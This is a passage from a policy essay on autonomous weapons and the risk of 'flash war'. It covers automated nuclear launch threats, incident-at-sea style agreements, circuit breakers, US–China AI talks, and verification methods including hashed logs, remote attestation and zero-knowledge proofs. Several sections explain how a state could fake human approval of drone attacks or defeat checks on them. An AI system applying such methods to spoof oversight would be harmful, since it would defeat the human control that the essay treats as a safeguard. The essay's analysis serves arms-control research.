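Accounts differ on how much Perimeter left for people to decide. Blair wrote that a small team only had to carry out mechanical procedures. David Hoffman's history of the Cold War arms race describes bunkers in which a few duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. If Hoffman is right, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the final choice to the officers.

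Hoffman's source was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter before it entered service in 1985. Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich thought it was stupid to keep the system secret, because it could deter only an adversary who knew about it. But Perimeter may have had another purpose, which required only Soviet leaders to know about it. In a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet source say that its builders meant it to stop those leaders from launching too early in a crisis, by assuring them that the Soviet Union would still retaliate if it was struck first.

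### Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

Perimeter was meant for defence. In August, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warned in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government might also automate its nuclear weapons to get away with aggression. Their evidence comes from three survey experiments in Britain, which they report in *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO attack. Participants then estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear launch if NATO attacked, and reported whether they would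 support British involvement.

| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make them more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 adults, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 adults, 2024 | Yes | No clear difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No, about 39% either way | Yes, by 9 percentage points |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 per cent when it was not, but 42 to 47 per cent still supported crossing it. The second experiment dropped a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision, which may be why automation had a weaker effect on backing down. The results suggest that automation can make a threat more effective, but they are too uneven to show how much or why.

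The politicians thought a launch equally likely in both versions but were more willing to back down when a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates in that case, or may have thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters. If the first explanation is right, uncertainty deters to some extent. But *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that explicit nuclear threats worked better on the public than ambiguous ones.

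The experiments also removed the hardest problem for anyone making such a threat, which is convincing the other side that the automated system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed this, but a real government would have to find out for itself. If it thought there was only an even chance that the system was on, the 12-point effect might shrink to about 6. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre doubted that anyone would believe a leader who claimed to have built a "dead hand" that nobody could stop.

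An automated threat needs a good deal of readability, because the rival has to know what will trigger the launch and believe that no person will prevent it. This complicates the case for openness. A government can reassure a rival by disclosing that a person must approve every launch, but it can also be completely open about an extremely dangerous system and threaten the rival with a launch that nobody can stop.

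### What could both sides want disclosed?

Outward behaviour is the best candidate of the four things that might be readable. Each navy could want to know how close the other's boats will come, what triggers their jamming and when they return fire. Disclosing these rules reveals few secrets, and each side can watch whether the other follows them. Neither would want to disclose its wartime tactics.

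Both rivals could also want to disclose that humans control their military systems, at least for nuclear weapons and decisions to start or widen a fight. A government that keeps people in charge of those decisions benefits if its rival believes it. The United States and China moved partway towards this in late 2024, when, as Singer notes, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A government that wants to frighten its rivals may refuse to make such a pledge, and Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has not made one. Human control is also much harder to prove than outward behaviour.

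Rivals mostly don't share an interest in revealing their capabilities. Coe and Vaynman observe that a state will reveal anything that helps it even without an agreement, so what it still hides is mostly what a rival could use against it. Limits that reassure a rival may be an exception, such as a boat that lacks the fuel to reach the rival's coast.

Neither side is likely to want to disclose its software's internal reasoning, because the details would mostly help a rival fool the software. After a fatal accident, though, both governments might accept a limited inspection of one boat's records if they would otherwise have to guess what happened.

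## Which rules have been proposed, and what have governments agreed?

Most workable proposals for preventing a flash war are rules about how drones and boats behave, because a rival can observe their behaviour but not their code. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, notes in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by the Brookings Institution, that the same AI software may run on military and civilian networks, and that outsiders can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. A treaty limiting military AI would depend on both distinctions. By contrast, a rule against coming within 500 metres of a foreign boat applies whether a captain, a remote pilot or a program is steering, and the other side can check compliance by radar.

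Arms-control specialists call such rules confidence-building measures, meaning steps that make unintended war less likely without banning a weapon. The term also covers hotlines and advance notice of military exercises.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at close range. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to keep well clear of each other and to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close by. It barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and barred aircraft from staging mock attacks. Each side also had to broadcast a warning, usually three to five days ahead, of any activity on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft.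 Officers from the two navies met every year to review the incidents that still occurred.

The agreement did not restrict either navy's weapons. It had no inspectors and didn't need them, because the captain of a ship affected by a breach could see it. Each navy also risked losing ships, so each had a reason to comply as long as the other did. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 CNAS report refers to the agreement's "perceived success". The word "perceived" is appropriate, since nobody knows how many collisions would have happened without the agreement.

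The agreement applied to the high seas, which left a gap in its coverage of contested waters. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed.

The United States and China have had less success with similar arrangements. Their 1998 maritime consultation agreement provided for meetings but set no detailed rules of conduct, which may partly explain why it didn't help. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot. The two countries agreed on rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, but Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents have continued.

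### Adapting the agreement to machines

The 1972 agreement defines aircraft as crewed, and warships as having a commander and a crew, so drones and most uncrewed boats probably fall outside it. Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on it, that would set out how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near foreign forces. It could also have states share information about deployments in disputed areas and give their militaries a way to ask each other questions. It wouldn't have to be legally binding, but states would need to write it down so that everyone had the same expectations.

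A captain can judge what "well clear" means in fog or a narrow strait, but a conventional autonomous boat needs a number. This can help, because negotiators can pick a number that gives people time to intervene. Two boats heading straight for each other at 30 knots each cover the kilometre between them in 32 seconds. If both have to slow to 10 knots at that distance, they take 97 seconds, which may be long enough for an operator to notice and call off the approach, and the rule doesn't restrict how fast either side's software can react.

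Precise rules also make violations easier to identify, including accidental ones. In the patrol boat story, the boat with the steering fault would have broken a speed limit, and the other fleet's software might have treated the breach as proof of hostility. An agreement therefore has to cover what happens after a breach. For example, it could require a boat that meets a rule-breaker to signal, back away and alert an operator before it jams anything.

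Ideally, the rules would be self-enforcing, meaning that breaking them would hurt the violator. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the ban on treachery in war, which includes pretending to surrender. An army that fakes surrenders teaches its enemy to ignore real ones. A minimum-distance rule is partly self-enforcing, since a boat that ignores it risks a collision. A rule against recording the other side's jamming signals would not be self-enforcing, because the recording would be useful and the rival would probably never find out.

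### Firing only when fired upon

A government could adopt the "shoot-second" rule by itself. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing that you will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. If both sides adopt the rule and their systems work, neither will fire first.

Defining what counts as being fired at is harder. Both fleets in the patrol-boat story could claim to have followed the rule, because one of them counted jamming as an attack. An agreement should therefore list what doesn't count, such as jamming, bright lights and close approaches. A stricter version would let a boat return fire only after something had hit it, so that it wouldn't fire because it mistook sun glint for a rocket flame. A navy might accept that restriction for an uncrewed boat, but it shouldn't for a crewed ship.

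The rule also puts no limit on the size of the reply. In the earlier worked example, both sides only returned fire after the first shot, and force still grew about 300-fold in a minute. A single malfunction could start the same escalation between two fleets that follow the shoot-second rule. A limit on the reply, such as firing only at the boat that fired, is therefore as important as the ban on firing first.

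### Markings and off-limits zones

States could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or a radio signal so that others know what they are facing. Horowitz and Scharre point out that fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles under it. But an observer can see the missiles, and cannot confirm from a light alone that a system is autonomous.

A navy might gain by marking its boats falsely. It could mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous, use it to shoot at somebody and blame the machine. Or it could mark an autonomous boat as remotely controlled, hoping that rivals would see any shot the boat fired as a deliberate warning. Even an honest marking could mislead if the boat changed modes during a patrol, or if the two navies defined "autonomous" differently.

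A marking that showed only that nobody was on board would be simpler, and it would help a rival judge how much harm a collision had done. But it might encourage attacks if a rival expected the restraint that Lin-Greenberg's teams showed after losing a drone.

Off-limits zones look more promising. Governments could keep autonomous systems out of places where a clash is likely or would endanger civilians, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. Radar can show that a boat has entered a zone but not whether software is steering it, so a workable ban would have to cover all uncrewed boats.

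Governments will find it hardest to agree on zones in the places that need them most, because a state that withdraws its boats from waters it claims may seem to be giving up the claim. Horowitz and Scharre think zones would work best where both sides acknowledge the dispute and already have arrangements to keep their forces apart. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 offers a partial solution, since it states that no country gives up its territorial claims by joining. A similar clause would protect a government's legal position, but it would do little to protect its leader politically if voters saw the boats withdraw.

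### Hotlines

In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. India and Pakistan also have one. A hotline could not interrupt an exchange in which each round trip takes two seconds, but it would be useful afterwards, when leaders need to know whether the other side gave an order.

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. A routine line between the officers who run the drones might work better, because answering it would be less of a political concession.

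Kahl proposes standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled system does something unintended. He also wants both sides to agree on ways to verify voices and text, since software can now imitate an official convincingly. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who also replied to Sisson, wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a real failure from a deliberate attack. These would help an honest government convince a doubtful rival, but only if the rival trusted the source of the evidence, such as a sealed recorder.

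### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose an automatic pause modelled on the circuit breakers that halt share trading. Governments would first agree on an "escalation metric", which might combine growth in the number of combatants, the opening of new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would then require every military AI system, including decision-support software, to contain a circuit breaker tied to that metric. If a conflict escalated too quickly, the breakers on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would stay on so that commanders could see what was happening.

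This proposal addresses speed more directly than the others, but it has no central operator, so each military would have to run its own breaker using its own sensors. If each side had an independent 90 per cent chance of noticing that the fighting had crossed the limit, both would stop in 81 per cent of cases. In 18 per cent, only one would stop, and the other, thinking the fighting was still within the limit, could destroy its forces.

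An aggressor could also stay just below the limit. If the breaker trips when either side loses five boats within ten minutes, an attacker can sink four every ten minutes, or 24 an hour. Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognise this danger and suggest designing the measure to detect subtler aggression and allowing defenders to respond in proportion. They accept that defenders may still suffer some tactical defeats. They think keeping a skirmish from becoming a war justifies those defeats, though defenders may disagree.

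An aggressor could benefit just as much from tripping the circuit breaker on purpose. It could seize an island in the first few minutes, trigger the pause, and keep the island while everyone else's weapons were idle.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite a precedent, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban on those weapons. It shows that states will sometimes accept intrusive rules. But its inspectors deal with stockpiles and factories, which change slowly, and have never had to stop an attack in progress.

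In a more modest version, which wouldn't need a shared measure, each navy could program its own fleet to stop firing after, say, 20 shots in a minute until an officer approved more. If the other side's boats only return fire, they would then stop too. If they keep attacking, the navy that stopped will lose boats. A breaker on one side is therefore much safer if the other side follows a shoot-second rule.

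### What is in force

None of these proposals for autonomous systems is in force between rivals. Existing commitments are mostly general, and none limits how fast conventional weapons may act.

| Commitment | Who is bound | Does it limit speed? | Does it require readability? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | No, only manoeuvres | Yes, through signals and advance notice | Each navy watches the other |
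| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 states, not legally | No | Only to a state's own staff | Nobody |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The United States and China, not legally | Only for decisions to use nuclear weapons | No | Nobody |
| US–China AI incident channel, 2026 | The United States and China, on terms still unclear | No | Possibly, through warnings of serious incidents | Nobody |
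| Geneva mandate, 2026 | 128 states, to work on a text | Not yet | Not yet | Nobody yet |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | American forces | No fixed limit | To operators | The Pentagon itself |

The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023 and opened a revised version for endorsement that November. The revised version left out the February version's call for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. Neither Russia nor China had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. It asks states to test their systems, train operators to resist automation bias, keep records that their own defence staff can audit, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures are sensible, but they mainly make systems more legible to their own operators, and a rival learns only what a state chooses to disclose.

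Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons in effect sets a minimum time for the most dangerous decision, whether to use them, because a person has to make it. The statement covers only that decision, so a president who ordered a launch because of an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still have complied. Kahl suggests adding a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, which would address the separate danger that a cyber exchange could spread into those systems.

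### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Sisson, one of the participants, wants the two countries to begin by agreeing on which causes of an AI crisis to tackle first. Ranking the causes by risk would require probabilities that nobody has. She therefore suggests either counting the foreseeable ways each type of system could cause a crisis or starting with the technology closest to deployment. Sun would also start with the technology closest to deployment, while monitoring less mature technology in case it advances suddenly.

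Kahl's list of possible measures is more concrete. In peacetime encounters, such as air intercepts or ships shadowing each other, both militaries would require a person's approval before any weapon fired. This would limit speed in the setting where a flash war seems most likely to begin. But a rival couldn't see whether a person had approved, and Sun warns that the human role in many systems is often little more than a formality. Kahl also suggests advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, which would be much easier to check.

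The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and resumed them in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, China's foreign ministry confirmed (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). The first session took place in September as part of the countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Washington had proposed a way for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

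At a summit later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls it AI, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A bigger problem is that it isn't clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

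On 10 November Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place.

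The channel could help in a case like the Medicare breach, where the victim heard nothing for three months. It may be less useful if a patrol boat opens fire. Economic officials have led much of the work, and Bessent has talked about advanced models, but the facts about a shooting would have to come from the officers who command the boats. A narrow definition of "incident" could also exclude errors like the false report about the Chinese ship, which was known only within the American military until reporters learned of it.

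### The decision in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, its members agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the members did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

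Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed to negotiate a treaty within a year, but all 128 members have to agree. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying Guardian reporting, attributes the weaker outcome to Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well. Washington had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement.

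The consensus rule also applies to the text, so any country with a large drone force can block limits it dislikes. A good text could still reduce the danger of a flash war, for example by limiting the time or area in which a weapon may operate without human involvement. But the convention applies to armed conflict, so even a binding text might not cover two navies circling the same islands in peacetime.

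### American policy

Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and a commander may be able to meet it by understanding a weapon and choosing when and where to release it.

Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Two of the exemptions fit the patrol boats almost exactly. One covers human-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment, such as another uncrewed boat. The other covers non-lethal, non-physical attacks on equipment, such as jamming. Each exemption makes sense alone, because jamming kills nobody and a boat may need to defend itself. In the story, though, the rules for jamming and self-defense together caused the battle, and a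 review of either fleet's weapons might have missed that risk unless the reviewers asked how a rival's software would respond.

The update ordered in June may have changed these exemptions. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026), the Pentagon will also unite its drone efforts under a new command, and a memo of 30 November sets a target for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

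More American drones would probably mean more encounters with rivals' drones. But a single command could make rules of conduct easier to adopt. If it had the authority, it could set the same distances and firing rules for every fleet, and its officers could meet their Chinese counterparts each year to review breaches of the rules, as American and Soviet naval officers did after 1972.

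## How could compliance be checked?

After a collision at sea, American and Soviet officers could compare accounts because both navies had seen it happen. A promise that a person will approve every shot is much harder to check, since a rival can't see whether a person or a machine ordered a patrol boat to fire.

Inspecting the boats beforehand doesn't help much, because a navy could make a remotely controlled boat autonomous by changing one setting minutes after the inspectors left. Altmann and Sauer add that remotely controlled and autonomous weapons can look identical, so inspectors couldn't tell which kind they were seeing by counting or measuring them, and that no state would let a rival read the software.

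Fujimoto and Benz recount how a sensor distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones under the 1987 treaty by measuring neutrons. This worked because the two kinds carried different sets of warheads. Software emits no comparable signal. Researchers are learning to interpret the insides of neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods can't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

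Thorough checking is unusual even for weapons that are easier to inspect than AI. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

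States often keep unverified promises, though. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But neither weapon is likely to decide a war, so a state gains little by breaking those bans. It might gain much more by secretly letting its drones shoot first.

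### What a rival can see from outside

The least intrusive check is to watch how the other side's forces behave. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) suggests two warning signs that no person is in control: a reaction that seems too fast, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its owner could plausibly have operators for. If an operator needs 30 seconds to approve each attack, a swarm that makes 60 attacks in a minute needs at least 30 operators. That rate would look suspicious if the only control ship nearby had ten consoles, although there might be more consoles ashore.

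These signs can reveal a breach but can't prove compliance. If a boat waits 20 seconds before firing, an officer may have approved the shot, or the navy may have programmed the delay to give that impression. A navy that planned to cheat could include such delays in every peacetime encounter and remove them on the first day of a war.

Rivals could also look for tests. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials that would be hard to hide. This is probably less true now, because a navy can do much of the testing in simulation. It can also test at sea with an idle operator at the console, which from a distance looks the same as an exercise under human control.

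### Limits that take longer to undo

A navy can change its software in minutes, but moving a fleet or refitting a boat takes much longer. A rival therefore gets some warning before the other side can break a limit on where its boats are or how they are equipped. The two sides could base their boats far from the disputed islands, store the boats' missiles separately, or allow only crewed vessels in the area.

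Suppose a navy keeps its missiles in a depot and needs three hours to move and load them. If a satellite photographs the depot and the pier every hour, the rival should get at least two hours' warning, provided the sky is clear and somebody looks at the pictures promptly. Nobody has to inspect any software. But for those three hours, the boats can't use the missiles to defend themselves or anything else.

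Altmann also proposes that states exchange photographs of their remotely controlled weapons, report the weapons' sizes, and let observers visit bases and exercises. European states have long done the same for tanks and other heavy weapons.

A complete ban on uncrewed armed vehicles would be simpler to check, because most of them have no room for a crew, as Gubrud and Altmann observe. Altmann thinks it is too late for that, since about 40 countries already have armed drones. A local version might still be possible, such as a rule that only crewed boats may come within 20 kilometres of the islands. Such a rule would put sailors at risk, and a crew doesn't guarantee human control. The Patriot batteries of 2003 had crews, but one still fired when its officer meant only to ready the launchers. An inspector who counts the people on board still can't tell from a distance whether their weapon is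 in automatic mode.

### The glass box

Since nobody can prove beforehand that a weapon has no autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann proposed to check afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack. Their scheme relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anybody changes even one bit of the file, it no longer produces the same code. The scheme works like this:

1. The operator and the responsible commander each have an identity code, perhaps in a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.
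2. The control console records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box" at the console stores the time and a hash of the record from the moments leading up to the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier".
4. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also records when the weapon fired, along with a hash of the weapon's own data.
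5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the identifiers from time to time and check that the boxes still work. The full records stay with the state that owns the weapon.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the full record, computes its hash and compares it with the stored one.

The device is called a "glass box", in contrast to a "black box", because everyone would know how it worked. If the recorded times show that the weapon fired before the console issued the command, the command can't have caused the shot. The console's identifier on the weapon is also evidence that the two were in contact. Together, the times and the identifier would make it hard for a navy to let a drone fire by itself and add an approval later.

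In Altmann's 2024 version, the organisation asks for records months after an attack, when they no longer help an enemy. A weapon that destroys itself on impact sends its data to the console first. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

The organisation could ask about randomly chosen attacks as well as suspicious ones. If one in ten of a navy's attacks had no human approval, a random sample of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Random checks also mean that no government has to accuse anyone. The treaty that bans chemical weapons lets members demand "challenge inspections", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place.

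### Ten minutes of log

Matching hashes are strong evidence that two files are identical. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any file into a hash of 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Suppose a drone from Country A logs its sensor data and every human command. At the end of each minute, it sends a hash of that minute's log to a neutral organisation. A minute of video and other data might take up 15 megabytes, but its hash is 32 bytes, so a day of hashes comes to only 46 kilobytes.

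At 02:14 the drone fires on a boat from Country B. B demands an explanation, and A releases the ten minutes of log that start at 02:06. The organisation computes a hash for each minute and compares it with the one it already has. If somebody in A has changed "automatic response" to "operator approved" in the entry for 02:14, that minute's hash won't match, though the other nine will. If all ten match, nobody has altered those minutes since the drone sent the hashes.

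The hashes normally reveal nothing about the log. But if a quiet minute produces a short, predictable entry, anyone with the hash could guess the entry, hash the guess and see whether the two hashes match. A can prevent this by adding a long random number to each minute's log before hashing it.

A match doesn't show that the log was accurate when the drone wrote it. If A's software writes "operator approved" every time the drone fires, the hash will still match when that entry is false. Software can now also generate a convincing video of an operator's hands, which was much harder in 2013.

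The log may also be incomplete. The order to fire might have come from a second computer that the recorder doesn't cover. Or A might have loosened the drone's firing rules at 01:50, before the ten minutes A chose to release, so the organisation should choose which minutes to open. Even a true and complete log covers only what the drone did that night, and the drone might have another mode that A is saving for a war.

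B can check some of the log against its own records. If A's log records B's boat as 400 metres away and moving at 31 knots, and the boat's navigation data matches, A probably didn't invent that part. But B can't use this method to check the entry it cares about most, the human approval.

Hashing once a minute would also be too slow for the fight between the patrol boats, in which six boats were sinking after 20 seconds. Hashing once a second would produce only 2.8 megabytes of hashes a day, but the boats would have to transmit the log too, because a hash is useless without it. If jamming cut the radio link, the log and the hashes might be lost with the boat.

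### Proving which software is running

Secure hardware could narrow some of these gaps. Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere what software it holds. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) explain the steps in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*. The checker sends the computer a random number. A protected part of the chip combines it with the contents of the program memory and signs the result with a secret key that ordinary software can't reach. The checker then compares the answer with the one the approved software should give. Because the number is new each time, the computer can't reuse an old answer.

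A rival that has never seen the software doesn't know what the approved version is, so attestation can show it only that the software hasn't changed. That would still be useful to a rival that has learned how a fleet behaves and worries about an unannounced update. A navy could let the rival confirm every month that the boats ran the same program, without revealing any of it. But the check wouldn't detect a hidden mode that was there from the start.

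Joia Neto and colleagues built a working prototype on an ordinary microcontroller, the kind of small chip that runs household devices. They assumed that an attacker could corrupt the software but couldn't tamper with the hardware. That assumption makes sense for a distant hacker, but in arms control the suspected cheat is the owner, who has the boat in its own dockyard and can wire the gun to a different computer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes attestation methods for drones and swarms, but these are also meant to catch intruders, not the drone's owner.

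Hardware-enabled guarantees would put the check inside the AI chip's package. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss an extra processor that makes verifiable statements about what an AI chip has done, or stops the chip from breaking agreed rules. They suggest that states might use it to prove that their drones require a human in the loop. The owner could stop the reports at any moment, and would have a strong reason to replace a processor that enforced the rules when a war began. Aarne and Petrie leave open how to prevent that, and they call the military use "quite speculative".

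Rivals would also have to trust the processor's maker. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. That might be acceptable in a data centre, but I doubt that any navy would accept guns that stop working when the output of its rival's chip differs from that of its own.

Testing finished chips is harder for weapons too. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who examine one device in every thousand in detail have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored ones. Training a large AI model in secret might require that many, but a navy cheating with 12 patrol boats would need only 12, and the same inspection would catch it about 1.2 per cent of the time.

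### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they are different colours. Ben puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Anna would have to guess, and the chance of her being right every time would be about one in a million. Ben ends up sure that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

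Computers can do something similar with calculations. A navy could give its rival a hash of a boat's neural network and later prove that this network had produced the output "hold fire" from a particular image, without revealing the network or the image.

This currently takes a long time. *Hermes Seal* (2026), a study of communications between self-driving vehicles, cites a method that needs 20 to 30 seconds to prove one run of VGG16, an older image-recognition network. That is far too slow for a drone fight, but investigators could wait for the proofs afterwards. At ten images a second, proofs for one minute of video would take about three to five hours.

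A larger difficulty is that the proof covers only the calculation. It can't show that the image came from the boat's camera, or that this network was controlling the gun. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that such a proof can limit what a government reveals but can't determine how much remaining risk its rival should accept.

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated either technique as a way to verify limits on a weapon. *ZAPS* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to confirm a drone's identity while keeping its flight path private, which is a different task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes hardware that would enforce mission rules on military drones, but its example is a fictional search-and-rescue exercise, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

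Most recent research on verifying AI agreements is about data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls even that research "nascent". Fujimoto and Benz want to extend this work to armed forces. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, one of their ideas is to track how much computing power each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. This might work for the large models that advise commanders, but it would probably miss the software on a patrol boat, because a network that distinguishes fishing vessels from attack craft needs very little computing power to train.

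### Can anyone check a speed limit?

None of these methods measures speed directly, although people in charge can lose control of a fight that moves too fast. The simplest rule would be a compulsory delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

A person can read only about 20 words in five seconds, so the delay wouldn't allow much thought, but it would greatly slow an escalating exchange. In the earlier worked example, each round trip took two seconds and force grew about 300-fold in a minute. If both sides waited an extra five seconds before every reply, a round trip would take 12 seconds and force would grow only 2.6-fold in a minute. If just one side waited, force would grow about fivefold, but that side might lose the fight.

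A rival with a good radar could time the gap between a provocation and a shot, but it couldn't see when the software made its recommendation. A side could therefore easily cheat by having its software recommend an attack on every foreign boat as soon as it came within a kilometre. After the five-second delay, its own boat could fire instantly at any time. To prevent this, the rule would have to start the delay at the event that justified the shot and make old recommendations expire.

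A secure chip could record whether the delay took place. The prototype by Joia Neto and colleagues does this for ordinary programs. If a task is supposed to pause for ten seconds, the signed report includes how long it really paused. This works only if the chip controls the gun.

A navy could also make the delay mechanical, for example with a launcher cover that takes five seconds to open. Inspectors could time it with a stopwatch, and the rival could see whether a boat at sea had its covers open. The owner could still fit a faster motor, but that would take longer than the few minutes needed to change software.

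Defensive weapons would need an exception. Gubrud and Altmann would let them fire automatically at incoming missiles, but only after giving a person as much time to decide as was safe. This rule is sensible but hard to check, because the right delay would be different for every missile.

### A judgement or a click?

An agreement could require a human's digital signature instead of a fixed delay. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can verify. A weapon could be built to fire only after receiving a new signature that names the target. The signature would prove that the key was used, but not that a person used it, because a program can hold a key as easily as a person can.

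Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026), in *A-Tag*, try to rule out the program with a phone-based system that signs a file only if the phone's motion sensors detect the tiny involuntary movements of a human hand. The error rate they cite for the detector amounts to about nine false acceptances in 61,000 attempts on Android phones and none in 40,000 on iPhones. As with attestation, the guarantee fails if the owner can modify the trusted parts of the device.

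Even when the system works, a signature shows only that a live person was there. Gharib and colleagues say it doesn't show who the person was, when they signed, or whether they had looked at the file. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) argues that the human role in some targeting systems is already only a "nominal input". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an operator can satisfy current American policy by merely scanning a recommendation before approving it.

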